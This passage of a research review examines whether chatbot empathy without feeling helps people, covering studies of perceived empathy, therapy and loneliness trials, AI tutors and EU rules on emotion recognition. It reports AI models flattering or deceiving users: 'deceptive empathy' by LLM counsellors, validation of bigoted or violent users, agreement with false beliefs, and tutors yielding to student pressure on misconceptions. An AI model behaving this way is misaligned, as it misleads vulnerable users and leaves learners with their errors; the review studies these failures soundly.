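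The participants had all used the same chatbot with the same instructions, though their conversations differed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's existing views of AI shaped how they took its empathy. That is plausible, but "not quite getting there" might also describe a real shortcoming in the chatbot's replies. One participant objected that the chatbot assumed everyone involved in the conflict was reasonable, when the whole problem was that they weren't. That complaint is about how the chatbot interpreted the situation, and it would be just as fair if a person had made the same mistake.

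This chatbot's task was to lead people through 11 questions and ask for more detail when an answer was vague. One user said the follow-ups had brought out important information, while another disliked questions they felt they had already answered. So adding exploration to a chatbot won't necessarily make it seem more empathic. Asking again about something the user has already explained may do more harm than asking nothing, since it shows that the chatbot hasn't used what they said.

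People can also feel cared for by a chatbot without believing that it cares about them. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 47-year-old man said of ChatGPT that he "felt cared for and listened to" even though he wasn't talking to a human. A 20-year-old whose father had died opened up more because he didn't feel like a burden, as he might have with a person whose patience was limited.

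Others distrust the warmth because it comes so easily. *A bridge, not a destination* analyses YouTube comments, including complaints that AI tells people what they want to hear. One regular user had asked whether their emotional maturity was really as rare as the AI claimed, or whether it was "just massaging my ego". One of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants also noted "lots of validation" and would have liked more of a challenge.

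### Do raters notice what is missing?

High ratings would be evidence against hollow empathy if raters noticed when a reply lacked interpretation or exploration. Most of these studies can't show whether raters notice, because a single question about how empathic a reply is doesn't reveal what they were looking for. Before drawing their sample, Ruben and colleagues removed answers that asked for more information, because such answers implied a longer conversation. That was sensible for their purposes, but their results can't show how people would have judged a doctor or chatbot that asked.

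When researchers ask about understanding separately, raters usually credit the AI with it. In the fourth experiment by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, where raters knew who had written each reply, GPT-4 scored higher than the crisis responders on both understanding (by 0.24 points) and caring (by 0.55 points). Their measure of understanding covered paraphrasing, asking more about the experience and expressing understanding, so a reply could score well without asking anything. Festor and colleagues found that AI advice scored higher than human advice on cognitive empathy but not consistently on emotional empathy, which is nearly the opposite of what "hollow" implies.

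Either those replies did contain some interpretation, or readers mistake fluent restatement for understanding. A pair of answers printed by Ruben and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell interpretation from restatement. A 28-year-old was terrified of having an untreated heart defect after reading that people with it live to 35 on average. ChatGPT said it was sorry, called the anxiety understandable and explained the condition clearly, but never mentioned the number that had caused the panic. The doctor's answer was less tidy, but it explained that the figure came from people who never get treatment and told the patient, "YOU are not a statistic." The paper prints the pair without its ratings, so it isn't clear which answer readers preferred, but a rater looking for validation and a calm tone could easily have chosen ChatGPT's.

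Liu and colleagues' data allow a more direct check, because they also ran EPITOME classifiers on the conversations. The human partners scored higher for interpretation (0.31 against 0.07) and the chatbots for emotional reaction (0.52 against 0.32). This looks like hollow empathy, except that the chatbots scored about the same as the human partners for exploration. If participants had noticed the missing interpretation, the chatbots that interpreted more should have seemed more empathic. Instead, the correlation between interpretation and perceived empathy was slightly negative for chatbots (−0.19), compared with 0.16 for human partners. Emotional reactions were associated with higher empathy ratings for both. All these correlations are weak, and the classifier is least reliable on interpretation, so the results can't settle whether participants noticed what was missing.

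Jisun's six untrained volunteers were the only people asked to pick the more understanding of two chatbot-style replies, and they did no better than guessing. Users in longer conversations may notice more. The person in *SENSE-7* who had to correct a plan four times learned why the question the chatbot hadn't asked mattered, which someone rating a single reply never finds out.

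## Does empathy with nothing felt behind it help or harm people?

A reply can earn high ratings and still leave its recipient no better off. Whether such replies help or harm people is a question that affects many. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion.

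Most of the main critics and defenders of empathic chatbots assume that the programs feel nothing, but they disagree about whether that matters. Some objections are predictions of harm, such as patients coping less well, and evidence could count against them. Others are moral claims about what people owe one another, which trials can't settle.

### Does a patient need a doctor who feels something?

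Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They limit the claim to medical care, where they take empathy to mean imagining what a situation feels like to a particular patient, guided by one's own emotional response. Doctors who do this notice changes in the patient's feelings as they happen, so they know what to pay attention to. A program, in their view, can only apply general rules about how people feel, so it would attend to the right thing only by accident.

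They cite three benefits of a doctor's empathy. Patients say more to a doctor who seems attuned to them. For example, a patient might say anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back" and give more detail only if the doctor responds to the anxiety. Patients are also more likely to follow treatment if they trust the doctor, and they tend to trust one who seems genuinely worried. Finally, cancer patients who sensed empathy when they heard their diagnosis coped better and looked for support more actively.

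All three findings are about what patients perceived in their doctors. Montemayor and colleagues say that a doctor needs no special inner experience, as long as the doctor's attention follows the patient's emotional shifts. Their argument can therefore be tested, because a chatbot that patients found attentive might bring the same benefits. Research comparing more and less empathic doctors can't rule that out. There is already some evidence against their argument about disclosure. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people told virtual agents more than they told other people, because they worried less about being judged.

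Another reply to the claim that machine empathy is impossible is that the claim relies on an unusually strict definition. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a 2026 plan for a review of research, points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Requiring a machine to feel something too is therefore stricter than usual. This is a good reply, but it doesn't defend hollow chatbots, because a chatbot that only says sorry fails the health-care definition too.

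How much empathy a patient needs from an AI may depend on its role. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes an AI care assistant, which mainly has to be helpful, from therapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, where feeling cared for is associated with better health.

The "immoral" half of the argument begins with deception. A person with dementia might take comfort from a chatbot because they believe it cares, and Montemayor and colleagues think that deceiving someone this way shows them too little respect. They object less if patients know they are talking to a chatbot, and would accept something like a "smart journal" that gives feedback on feelings. But they would not call it empathy, because health systems are short of money and they fear the label would lower people's expectations of human care.

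High user ratings don't rule out the possibility that chatbots will replace human care, because care could decline in a hospital even if all its patients liked the chatbot. Data on staff hours would be more relevant. If a hospital used chatbots and kept the same number of nurses, that would be evidence against this prediction.

*The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"*, an essay in the bioethics journal Hastings Center Report, raises an objection that no such evidence could answer. It argues that patients can rightly expect mutual recognition, in which two people acknowledge each other as persons, and that a chatbot can't provide it. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that a chatbot is worse than nothing, which may be the real alternative for someone on a long waiting list.

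### Does empathy have to cost the giver something?

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, gives two explanations for the label effect. First, once people know that an AI wrote a reply, they can't believe that anyone is sharing their pain or joy. Second, giving someone limited time and effort shows that they matter, and an AI's attention can't show this because the AI spends no time or emotion.

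Some evidence supports the argument about cost. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), a summary of research by Perry and others, reports that participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot would have answered at once. Willingness to wait is stronger evidence than a rating because waiting is a burden. Still, someone who can't sleep for worry might choose differently from a study participant.

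Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply that attitudes to AI can change. They cite an experiment in which people told that an AI had caring motives found it more empathetic than people told it had manipulative motives or none. The experiment shows that perceptions are flexible, but it also suggests, worryingly, that a company could make a chatbot seem more empathetic just by describing it as caring.

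They also argue that empathy can be valuable whatever the recipient thinks of it, as a parent's empathy is to a child who doesn't recognise it. But the parent cares about the child, and the dispute is over whether a chatbot's display of empathy is worth anything without caring.

Against the claim that people value empathy because it takes effort, Tagesson and Stenseke cite a study in which people became more empathic after learning that empathy is unlimited, and were more likely to hug a member of another social group. They expect that the recipients would have valued these hugs no less had they known the huggers believed this. That is a guess, and a hug takes some effort even from a person who thinks empathy never runs out.

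Their most interesting suggestion is a personalised AI that treats one user as more important than anyone else. People might well find it more convincing than a chatbot that is equally kind to everybody. But a company could run a million copies, each devoted to a different user, so the devotion would be very little evidence of any one user's importance.

Perry's argument plausibly explains why many people prefer a human, but support that takes the giver no effort could still do good. Inzlicht and colleagues compare chatbots to characters in a television drama, who can move viewers even though viewers know they are fictional.

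Perry seems to accept part of this. In a talk reported by the student newspaper The Justice (*Psychology department colloquium*, 2026), Perry said that AI can discuss emotions, suggest what someone might be feeling and help them regulate it, but can't help a person who needs somebody to share an experience. The abilities Perry grants AI are close to interpretation. If that is right, a hollow chatbot offers plenty of sympathy that it can't mean but little of the understanding it could provide.

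### Is "I'm sorry" a lie?

Sherry Turkle calls what chatbots offer "pretend empathy". Her reason is that the replies come from the internet and not from lived experience (Harvard Gazette, *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends*, 2023). She concedes that many people find the pretence fairly satisfying, but doesn't regard this as a defence (Harvard Gazette, *Lifting a few with my chatbot*, 2024). She even calls it a deception whenever a program says "I" (Cooperman, *Artificial Intimacy*, 2026).

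That seems too strong, since "I can't open that file" is unlikely to mislead anyone about a program's inner life. Statements of feeling are more serious. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), a comparison of AI and human counsellors, says that an AI counsellor can't truthfully offer even basic assurances such as "I understand" or "I'm sorry that happened". *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* also calls a chatbot's claim to share an experience untruthful, but accepts that the reply may still do some good.

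The objection applies most to claims of feeling, such as telling the student who failed statistics "I really feel for you". "Failing the same course twice can bring a lot of shame" makes no claim about the chatbot, and neither does asking whether the exam or telling the parents weighs on them more, although a reader may hear curiosity in the question. Developers could avoid much of the deception by cutting claims of feeling and keeping the interpretation and the questions. "I'm sorry" is a borderline case, because people also say it out of politeness.

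Defenders of empathic AI also oppose deception. Inzlicht and colleagues say users deserve to know where the words come from, and call it manipulative to hide this. But a disclaimer may not be enough. When they tried ChatGPT, its replies included a statement that it couldn't share feelings as people do, but also wording that implied it did.

In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) worry that a person can know a chatbot feels nothing and still respond as if it did. They call the illusion that a chatbot understands "emotional plausibility" and the user's recognition that it isn't sentient "emotional truth". In early 2025, they tried ten prompts, such as "I'm feeling lonely", on each of six chatbots and noted features that encourage the illusion, such as affirming language and text that appears gradually.

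One of the two researchers ran all 60 interactions. The audit did not measure what users believed, so it shows that these features are common but not that they mislead people. Bhat and Long's example of gradual text is also weaker than they suggest. Language models produce text piece by piece, so at least some of the delay is real, though Bhat and Long say the whole reply usually exists almost at once.

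In *The compassion illusion*, K. G. and Joseph (2025) use the title phrase for the mistake of thinking that something shares an emotion when it only recognizes it. They fear that people who get used to an endlessly patient chatbot will find their friends disappointing, lose patience with awkward conversations and see less of other people. The article is an opinion piece without new data, but researchers could test the prediction by following the same people over time. Inzlicht and colleagues list nearly the same risk, so the two sides agree more than their titles suggest.

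K. G. and Joseph also write that machines "never misinterpret", which is plainly wrong, as users in *SENSE-7* found. But their argument depends only on the chatbot being always available and never annoyed. Such a chatbot could draw people away from their friends even if it often misunderstood them.

### What counsellors found

Ethical worries about empathy are common in research on mental-health chatbots. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a 2025 review, found that 29 of 101 articles mentioned empathy or a lack of humanness. Many of the points it collects are arguments or opinions, such as the claim that people want their problems recognized and not a superficial simulation of compassion.

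In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) worked for 18 months with three licensed psychologists and seven trained peer counsellors to examine 137 sessions in which a language model acted as the therapist. Peer counsellors used the model to counsel themselves in 110 sessions, and the other 27 were simulated. The researchers compared the model's behaviour with professional codes, such as that of the American Psychological Association, and identified 15 kinds of ethical violation, grouped under five themes.

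One theme in Brown University's *New study* (2025) is "deceptive empathy", which means creating a false sense of empathy with users. Another is a lack of contextual understanding, where the model ignores a person's lived experience and offers oversimplified, one-size-fits-all help. These match the two complaints about hollow chatbots, that they don't feel and that they don't understand. Fixing one problem would not automatically fix the other, since a chatbot could stop saying "I understand" and still give everyone the same advice.

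The study is good evidence that trained people recognise these faults in real sessions, but it was not designed to measure whether clients get better or worse, so it can't show how much harm deceptive empathy does. A rule written for human therapists also may not fully apply to chatbots. A therapist who fakes concern betrays a client who had reason to expect real concern, but someone who knowingly opens a chatbot may not expect it.

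### Should a chatbot soothe a feeling it can't judge?

*Computer says "No"* (Curry and Cercas Curry, 2022) raises a different objection to empathic chatbots. It argues that emotions show people what they value and move them to act. If a boss passes over the best candidate because of her gender, a colleague's anger may lead to a formal complaint. If a chatbot calms the colleague down, they feel better but are less likely to complain.

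Emotions can also go wrong, and Curry and Cercas Curry distinguish several ways:

- An emotion may not fit the situation, like fear where there is no danger.
- It may fit but rest on bad reasons. Tsunamis are dangerous, but not because they cause genetic mutations.
- It may be unwise, like showing anger to someone with a gun.
- It may be morally objectionable, like pleasure in another person's pain.

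Pleasant emotions can fail in the same ways, as when someone is proud of a nephew's exam result but the nephew cheated. A friend who knows the person can take this into account, and might encourage anger in someone who rarely stands up for themselves. Curry and Cercas Curry think a chatbot doesn't understand emotions well enough to make such judgments, has no sound values to guide it, and can't be accountable if it gets one wrong.

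The student may be judging themselves too harshly if they feel ashamed about the exam, but anger at a lecturer who kept cancelling classes might be fully justified. A chatbot that replies "Anyone would be upset" validates either feeling without finding out which one the student has, or why.

The natural reply is that understanding a feeling doesn't mean approving of it, and that a chatbot can ask before it takes a side. Curry and Cercas Curry are also suspicious of questions, but specifically those meant to amplify or calm an emotion. A question asked to find out what happened serves a different purpose, and a friend would need to ask it too. Curry and Cercas Curry also accept that validation may help in psychotherapy and educational chatbots, two of the uses people care about most.

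Their central claim can be tested, because researchers can check whether a model tells a fitting emotion from an unfitting one. Much of the evidence so far supports their concern. GPT-3.5 praised an anti-Muslim user's courage in tests by Cuadra and colleagues, and models trained for warmth agreed with more false beliefs. Bhat and Long report that Character.AI and Replika sometimes answered prompts about violent ideas with warm support. But these failures of particular models don't show that every chatbot must fail, and later tests have found that models can often, though far from always, work out what someone feels and why.

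### Can people benefit whatever lies behind the words?

Inzlicht and colleagues set aside whether AI can have empathy and ask how its words affect the recipient. They argue that people's lives may go better if they feel understood and cared for, whatever produced the words. The four had previously disagreed about whether empathy is a good thing at all, so their agreement here is notable.

They also argue that chatbots lack some human weaknesses. People tire of empathising, avoid it with strangers and favour their own group, but ChatGPT showed none of these tendencies in the authors' informal test, which covered no other chatbot. By contrast, Cuadra and colleagues found that GPT-4 helped some patients and refused others depending on their identity.

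Better evidence comes from an experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018), in which people who talked about their feelings benefited as much when they thought their partner was a chatbot as when they thought it was a person. A human wrote the supposed chatbot's replies, so the experiment shows little about what real chatbots can do. But it is evidence against the idea that support stops working once people believe it comes from a machine.

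The best reply to Inzlicht and colleagues is that people can feel better after a conversation without being better off. They take this seriously, warning that unconditional empathy could make people self-centred or encourage someone who wants to exploit a partner, and they call the long-term effects an open question. Their claim is therefore the one that evidence could most easily refute, since it would be wrong if people felt cared for but their lives got no better, or got worse.

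### What trials have measured

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results on loneliness. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, people who talked to the companion daily for a week felt less lonely after each day's conversation. A further study found that feeling heard helped explain the reduction more than the chatbot's performance did.

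That last result bears directly on hollow empathy, but "feeling heard" is self-reported. Someone may feel heard because a chatbot identified their shame, asked a good question or was simply nice. A week is also too short to tell whether people come to neglect their friends.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them had access to Therabot and the other 104 were on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 0-to-27 symptom questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot, and the advantage was still there at eight weeks.

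These substantial benefits are hard to reconcile with the view that unfelt empathy can't help anyone who is ill. But the researchers had trained Therabot on therapy dialogues written by experts and monitored its messages for safety, so the result may not apply to ordinary chatbots. Because the comparison group was on a waiting list and knew it was getting no treatment, the trial also can't separate the effect of Therabot's empathy from the effects of its therapy exercises, regular attention or the hope that treatment would work. Comparing Therabot with a version that gave the same exercises in a plain, unsympathetic style would have shown more about the effect of empathy.

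Studies of longer everyday use are less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

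However, participants chose how long to chat, so it's unclear whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people talk more to chatbots. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for four weeks was better or worse for participants than not using it.

Young people in the Gallup survey who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers likewise say they can't tell which caused which, or whether something else explains both. Most young people in the survey don't seem to have given up on human company, since about 93 per cent had at least one strong friendship in person. Gault reports that in most countries, those with AI friends were more likely to rate the relationship as medium quality than as high or low, although almost half of Australians with AI friends rated theirs as high quality, compared with 12 per cent of Poles.

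The main gap in the evidence is that none of these trials varied interpretation or follow-up separately from warmth. De Freitas and colleagues come closest by measuring whether people felt heard, but their results don't show which part of the replies was responsible for that. Fang and colleagues varied how engaging the chatbot's voice was, which is nearer to warmth than to understanding. Chatbots have helped some people, and heavy use is associated with loneliness, but these results don't show whether a hollow reply helps less than one that also interprets what the user feels and asks about it.

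Researchers could test this by giving people in distress one of four versions of the same chatbot. Two would be warm and two neutral in tone, and one of each pair would also interpret feelings and follow up on them. Another group would get no chatbot, and everyone else would know they were talking to an AI. The researchers would need to measure how each conversation felt, as well as symptoms, loneliness and time with friends some months later. If the version that was only warm helped as much as the warm one that also interpreted and followed up, failing to do those things would be mostly a fault of style. If the neutral version that interpreted and followed up helped just as much, a chatbot could help people without expressing sympathy.

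## What does this mean for a chatbot that tutors?

Comforting a friend can be worthwhile even if it only helps for an evening, but a tutor has to do more, since a student who feels better can still fail the next exam. Different feelings call for different teaching, so the tutor needs to interpret a feeling before responding to it.

### One message, three students

Suppose three students are working on the same statistics problem, and each types "I don't get it." One has noticed that two results seem to contradict each other and is close to seeing why. Another got bored and stopped paying attention ten minutes ago. The third keeps worrying about failing again. A chatbot might tell all of them, "Don't worry, everyone finds this hard." The worried student may need to hear that, but it could lead the first student to drop a problem they had nearly solved, and it does nothing to interest the bored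 student.

In *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of tutoring programs that respond to emotion, D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues explain that feelings probably affect learning indirectly, by changing how a student thinks. Thoughts of failure, for example, take up working memory, which can hold only a little information at once. Frustration may focus attention, but extreme frustration produces a kind of tunnel vision. Boredom usually follows a lapse of attention, and a student who isn't paying attention learns little.

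Confusion is different because it can be useful. A confused student has often noticed a contradiction, and resolving it takes hard thinking. The review suggests that students learn more from this thinking than from the confusion itself. One group of researchers tried to confuse students with an educational game in which two animated characters contradicted each other about a badly designed experiment, and the student had to step in. A tutor that soothes every confused student might remove the reason to think, while one that ignores confusion might let it turn into frustration.

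These feelings are common in lessons. Across five older studies of people learning with a program called AutoTutor, engagement made up 24 per cent of the observations, boredom 18, confusion 17 and frustration 13. *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics*, a 2025 study, found something similar in 16,986 conversational turns between 261 American undergraduates and PyTutor, a tutor based on a language model. Students were mildly positive overall and often confused or curious. They were frustrated less often, and their negative feelings often passed quickly. However, three language models inferred the feelings from the conversations, so a bored student who typed politely might have looked content.

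### The student prepares for the retake

The student who failed statistics is now revising and writes, "I've read the chapter on p-values four times and I still get the questions wrong." A tutor that only reacts might answer, "I'm so sorry, that sounds really frustrating. Don't give up!" The student replies, "But I did exactly what the book says." The tutor says the student should be proud of working so hard. After these four turns, the student may feel slightly better, but neither of them has found the mistake.

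A better tutor could answer the same opening message with "Four readings and no progress would make most people doubt themselves. Can you show me one answer you got wrong, and how you reached it?" The student writes, "A drug trial had p = 0.03, so I said there's a 3 per cent chance the drug doesn't work." The tutor can now respond to that misunderstanding: "You're reading 3 per cent as the chance that the drug is useless. If we knew it was useless, how often would a trial still look this good by luck?"

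That last question describes what a p-value measures. The chance that the drug is useless is different, because it also depends on how many useless drugs people test. If researchers test 100 drugs and 90 do nothing, about 2.7 of the useless ones will reach p = 0.03 or lower by luck. If eight of the ten working drugs also reach it, useless drugs make up 2.7 of the 10.7 positive results, or about 25 per cent.

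In the second conversation, the tutor interprets the student's feelings in one short sentence and asks mainly about the student's reasoning. EPITOME gives higher scores to questions about feelings and experiences, so it might score this question low. But the student's reply explains both the discouragement and the wrong answers, because the student had been reading every page with the same mistaken idea. More sympathy would not have revealed that idea, and another explanation of the whole chapter might not have helped, since the student had already read one four times.

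### What AutoTutor's experiments found

The best-known experiment on emotional support from a computer tutor predates today's chatbots. It used AutoTutor, a system developed by Graesser, D'Mello and others at the University of Memphis that teaches subjects such as physics and computer literacy through conversation with an animated character. An emotion-sensitive version used the student's face, posture and responses to estimate whether the student was bored, confused, frustrated or neutral. It was right about half the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

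The program then picked a suitable line from a prepared list and adjusted the character's face and voice. It might tell a bored student, "This stuff can be kind of dull sometimes." It attributed confusion to the material or to itself, never to the student. Its hints and explanations followed the same rules as before, so the experiment tested the effect of adding emotional support without changing the teaching.

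The researchers randomly assigned 84 people to the emotional or the ordinary version for two 30-minute sessions. Students who started with little knowledge gained nothing extra from the emotional version in the first session, but in the second they learned more from it than from the ordinary one, by about 0.71 standard deviations. Students who already knew more learned less with the emotional version in the first session and did not benefit from it in the second. Graesser told Education Week (2009), "You don't want a tutor to get emotional too quick," and suggested that students need some ordinary tutoring first to form a bond.

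That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Splitting 84 people by version and prior knowledge leaves roughly 21 in each group, so the estimates are imprecise. The emotional version also changed the words, face and voice together, which makes their effects hard to separate. More importantly for hollow empathy, no group received the same supportive lines at random moments. The weaker students might have benefited from any encouragement, whether or not the program had identified their feelings.

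Another experiment in the review did include such a comparison. ITSPOKE, a physics tutor that students spoke to, checked their voices for uncertainty. If a student gave a correct answer but sounded unsure, an adapted version explained further or asked follow-up questions. Forbes-Riley and Litman assigned 72 students to get this extra teaching when they seemed uncertain, at random points, or not at all. Students who got it when they seemed uncertain learned slightly more than the others, but the difference wasn't significant. The program often failed to recognise uncertainty, so the approach may work better than this test showed.

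A third program, GazeTutor, tracked students' eyes and told them to pay attention when they looked away, then repeated what they had missed. In an experiment with 48 students, this improved their answers to questions that required deep reasoning. Students with high academic aptitude gained most and those with low aptitude did somewhat worse, whereas AutoTutor had helped less knowledgeable students. These results don't conflict, because GazeTutor gave reminders rather than encouragement, and the students were compared by aptitude rather than prior knowledge. But they are a reason not to assume that weaker students always need more emotional support.

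### Encouragement without diagnosis

Evaluations of language-model tutors increasingly separate how encouraging a reply is from how well it deals with a mistake. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, using 192 mathematics conversations that end with a student's error or confusion. Seven language models each wrote the tutor's next reply, and the researchers also included the human tutors' replies, labelled expert or novice. Four trained annotators judged every reply on eight qualities. The table shows, for some of the tutors, the percentage of replies that met the standard on five of these qualities.

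| Tutor | Identified the mistake | Located it | Gave useful guidance | Made the next step clear | Encouraging tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice people | 43 | 17 | 12 | 2 | 90 |
| Expert people | 76 | 63 | 67 | 76 | 92 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 84 | 76 | 46 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 94 | 84 | 77 | 74 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet | 85 | 70 | 59 | 61 | 55 |
| Mistral | 93 | 73 | 64 | 70 | 15 |

The human novices came closest to hollow empathy here, with vague lines like "this is a good try". The models were good at finding the error and usually neutral in tone, almost the reverse of the chatbots in the study by Cuadra and colleagues. The novices' figures come from only 60 conversations about elementary arithmetic, so they are a poor estimate of how novice tutors perform in general. But the results show that language models don't automatically respond to every kind of trouble with sympathy. The prompt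 told these models to act as expert tutors, and the students had made arithmetic mistakes but weren't necessarily upset.

Finding an arithmetic mistake is also different from working out how the student feels. The eight qualities include whether a reply sounds encouraging, but not whether the encouragement suits the student. A tutor could get full marks for telling bored, puzzled and anxious students alike that they were doing brilliantly. GPT-4 also gave away the answer in about 47 per cent of its replies, a fault that matters for learning.

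People assigned the scores, and automatic scoring would have been much less reliable. Maurya and colleagues also tried two language models as judges, and most of the models' ratings correlated negatively with the human ones. These models were fairly small, but later systems have struggled too. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports that the best systems in a 2025 competition scored between about 0.58 and 0.72 out of 1 at reproducing human judgments of four teaching skills.

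### Do chatbot tutors find out what is wrong?

In everyday use, chatbots seem to explain far more than they ask. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee and Park, 2026) graded 14,637 chatbot replies to 203 students on a university course, using a five-level scale of how directly each reply helped with the task. More than 95 per cent fell into the levels "Explaining" or "Solving". The student with the p-value problem would probably have got another explanation.

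That isn't necessarily bad, since many students ask for an explanation and are happy to get one. Once Lee and Park accounted for students' earlier achievement and behaviour in the conversations, knowing how directly the chatbot helped did little to improve predictions of later exam results. Their scale doesn't measure empathy, so it can't show whether a student's distress changed what the chatbot did.

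*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that human teachers in one collection of mathematics conversations resolved the student's confusion about 89 per cent of the time, mostly by asking questions that led the student towards the answer. A language model played the students, which weakens the evidence that asking questions would work as well with real students, who might simply leave the conversation. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) cites research showing that simulated students rarely get frustrated and tend to accept a tutor's feedback without resistance.

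*TutorCaseBench* is meant to include more difficult students. Its developers used language models to turn 300 published case studies into 923 short scenarios, each ending with a student who refuses to work, withdraws, becomes distressed or struggles in some other way. Eleven models wrote what the tutor should say next or do over the following weeks. Each scenario had two or three criteria on average, drawn from what had helped that kind of student, and a response passed if it met at least one of them.

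The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 55.8 per cent of the time, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 54.7 per cent. Claude did better with immediate replies (67.0 per cent) than with longer plans (43.3 per cent). Models were better at choosing a suitable strategy from a list than at writing a suitable response, which resembles the gap between recognising a feeling and using it in a reply. But a response could fail simply because its approach was missing from the case study, and a language model graded the responses. Only 13.7 per cent of the scenarios were about emotional distress, so the overall scores are weak evidence of how well chatbot tutors handle an upset student.

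### Does empathy help anyone learn?

The most relevant experiments with language-model tutors come from English teaching. *Using Adaptive Empathetic Responses for Teaching English* (2024) introduced a chatbot that looked for signs of frustration or anxiety and gave feedback to match. A follow-up, *EDEN* (2024), assigned each of 31 Mandarin speakers to one of three versions. One gave no empathetic feedback, another chose a stock phrase at random, and the third used ChatGPT to write feedback for each learner. The versions were otherwise the same, including their grammar corrections.

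This design compares generic warmth with a response to the individual, which AutoTutor's experiment didn't do. But each version had only about ten users, and the researchers wanted to know whether learners felt supported and became more persistent. Persistence may well help someone learn a language, but it doesn't show whether their English improved.

Three large trials in 2026 measured results in school subjects or courses, but none isolated the effect of empathy. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low found that Khan Academy with an AI tutor produced small gains in Tennessee, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* found that access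 to an AI tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

There is no good evidence yet on whether a language-model tutor that interprets feelings teaches better than an equally competent one that doesn't. High ratings for empathy don't show that students learn more. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of how such tutors work, warns that human ratings, model ratings, simulated students and later tests of real students are not interchangeable as evidence of learning.

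### Correcting a student who pleads

A tutor also has to correct people who may not want to be corrected. The student might write, "Please tell me I've got this one right. I can't take another wrong answer today." A kind and accurate reply could be "You've clearly had a discouraging day, and you were right to look at the p-value. But 3 per cent isn't the chance that the drug is useless." A tutor that gives in might write, "That's a perfectly good way to think about it." Both replies are warm, but the second leaves the student to make the same mistake in the exam.

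In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe EduFrameTrap, a test of whether a tutor still corrects a student's misconception after the student applies pressure. It contains 360 misconceptions from six subjects. In each conversation, the student defends one of them by using advanced jargon, citing an authority such as class notes, or asking the tutor to spare their feelings. The student also has one of three levels of confidence, which makes 3,240 conversations in all.

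GPT-5.2 yielded more often to authority and emotional appeals than to jargon, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was often misled by jargon. Two models are too few to show how common the problem is among tutors, but the results suggest that a model that resists one kind of pressure may yield to another. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments suggest that training a tutor to sound warm could make it yield more easily.

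Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that softening a correction can be reasonable, since harsh feedback can make some students give up. They count a reply as a failure only if it endorses the misconception or substantially blurs the correction, not if it is merely warm or cautious. Their test may still be too strict, because it scores the reply that comes straight after the pressure. It would fail a tutor that comforted the student first and returned to the mistake one message later. A good teacher might sometimes do that, provided they did return to the mistake.

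### What European law forbids

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans selling or using AI systems to "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Taken alone, the quoted words would seem to cover a chatbot that infers from a typed message that a student is discouraged.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) interpret the ban more narrowly. Elsewhere, the Act defines emotion recognition systems as ones that use biometric data, meaning data from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The guidelines apply the same limit to the ban for consistency. Under this interpretation, the ban doesn't cover inferring emotion from written text, but the way a person types does count as biometric data.

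A tutor may therefore infer discouragement from the words "I failed again", but not from how hesitantly the student typed them. The table shows how the guidelines apply to this and other cases.

| What the system does | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Infers a student's feelings only from the words they type | No |
| Infers them from typing rhythm, facial expression or posture at school | Yes |
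| Recognises emotions in a language app that someone uses privately | No |
| Recognises emotions in the same app when a school requires it | Yes |
| Tracks eye movements in an online exam to detect cheating | No, unless it also infers feelings such as anxiety |
| Recognises emotions to monitor students' well-being or motivation | Yes |
| Recognises emotions to assist a student with autism | No, under the medical exception |

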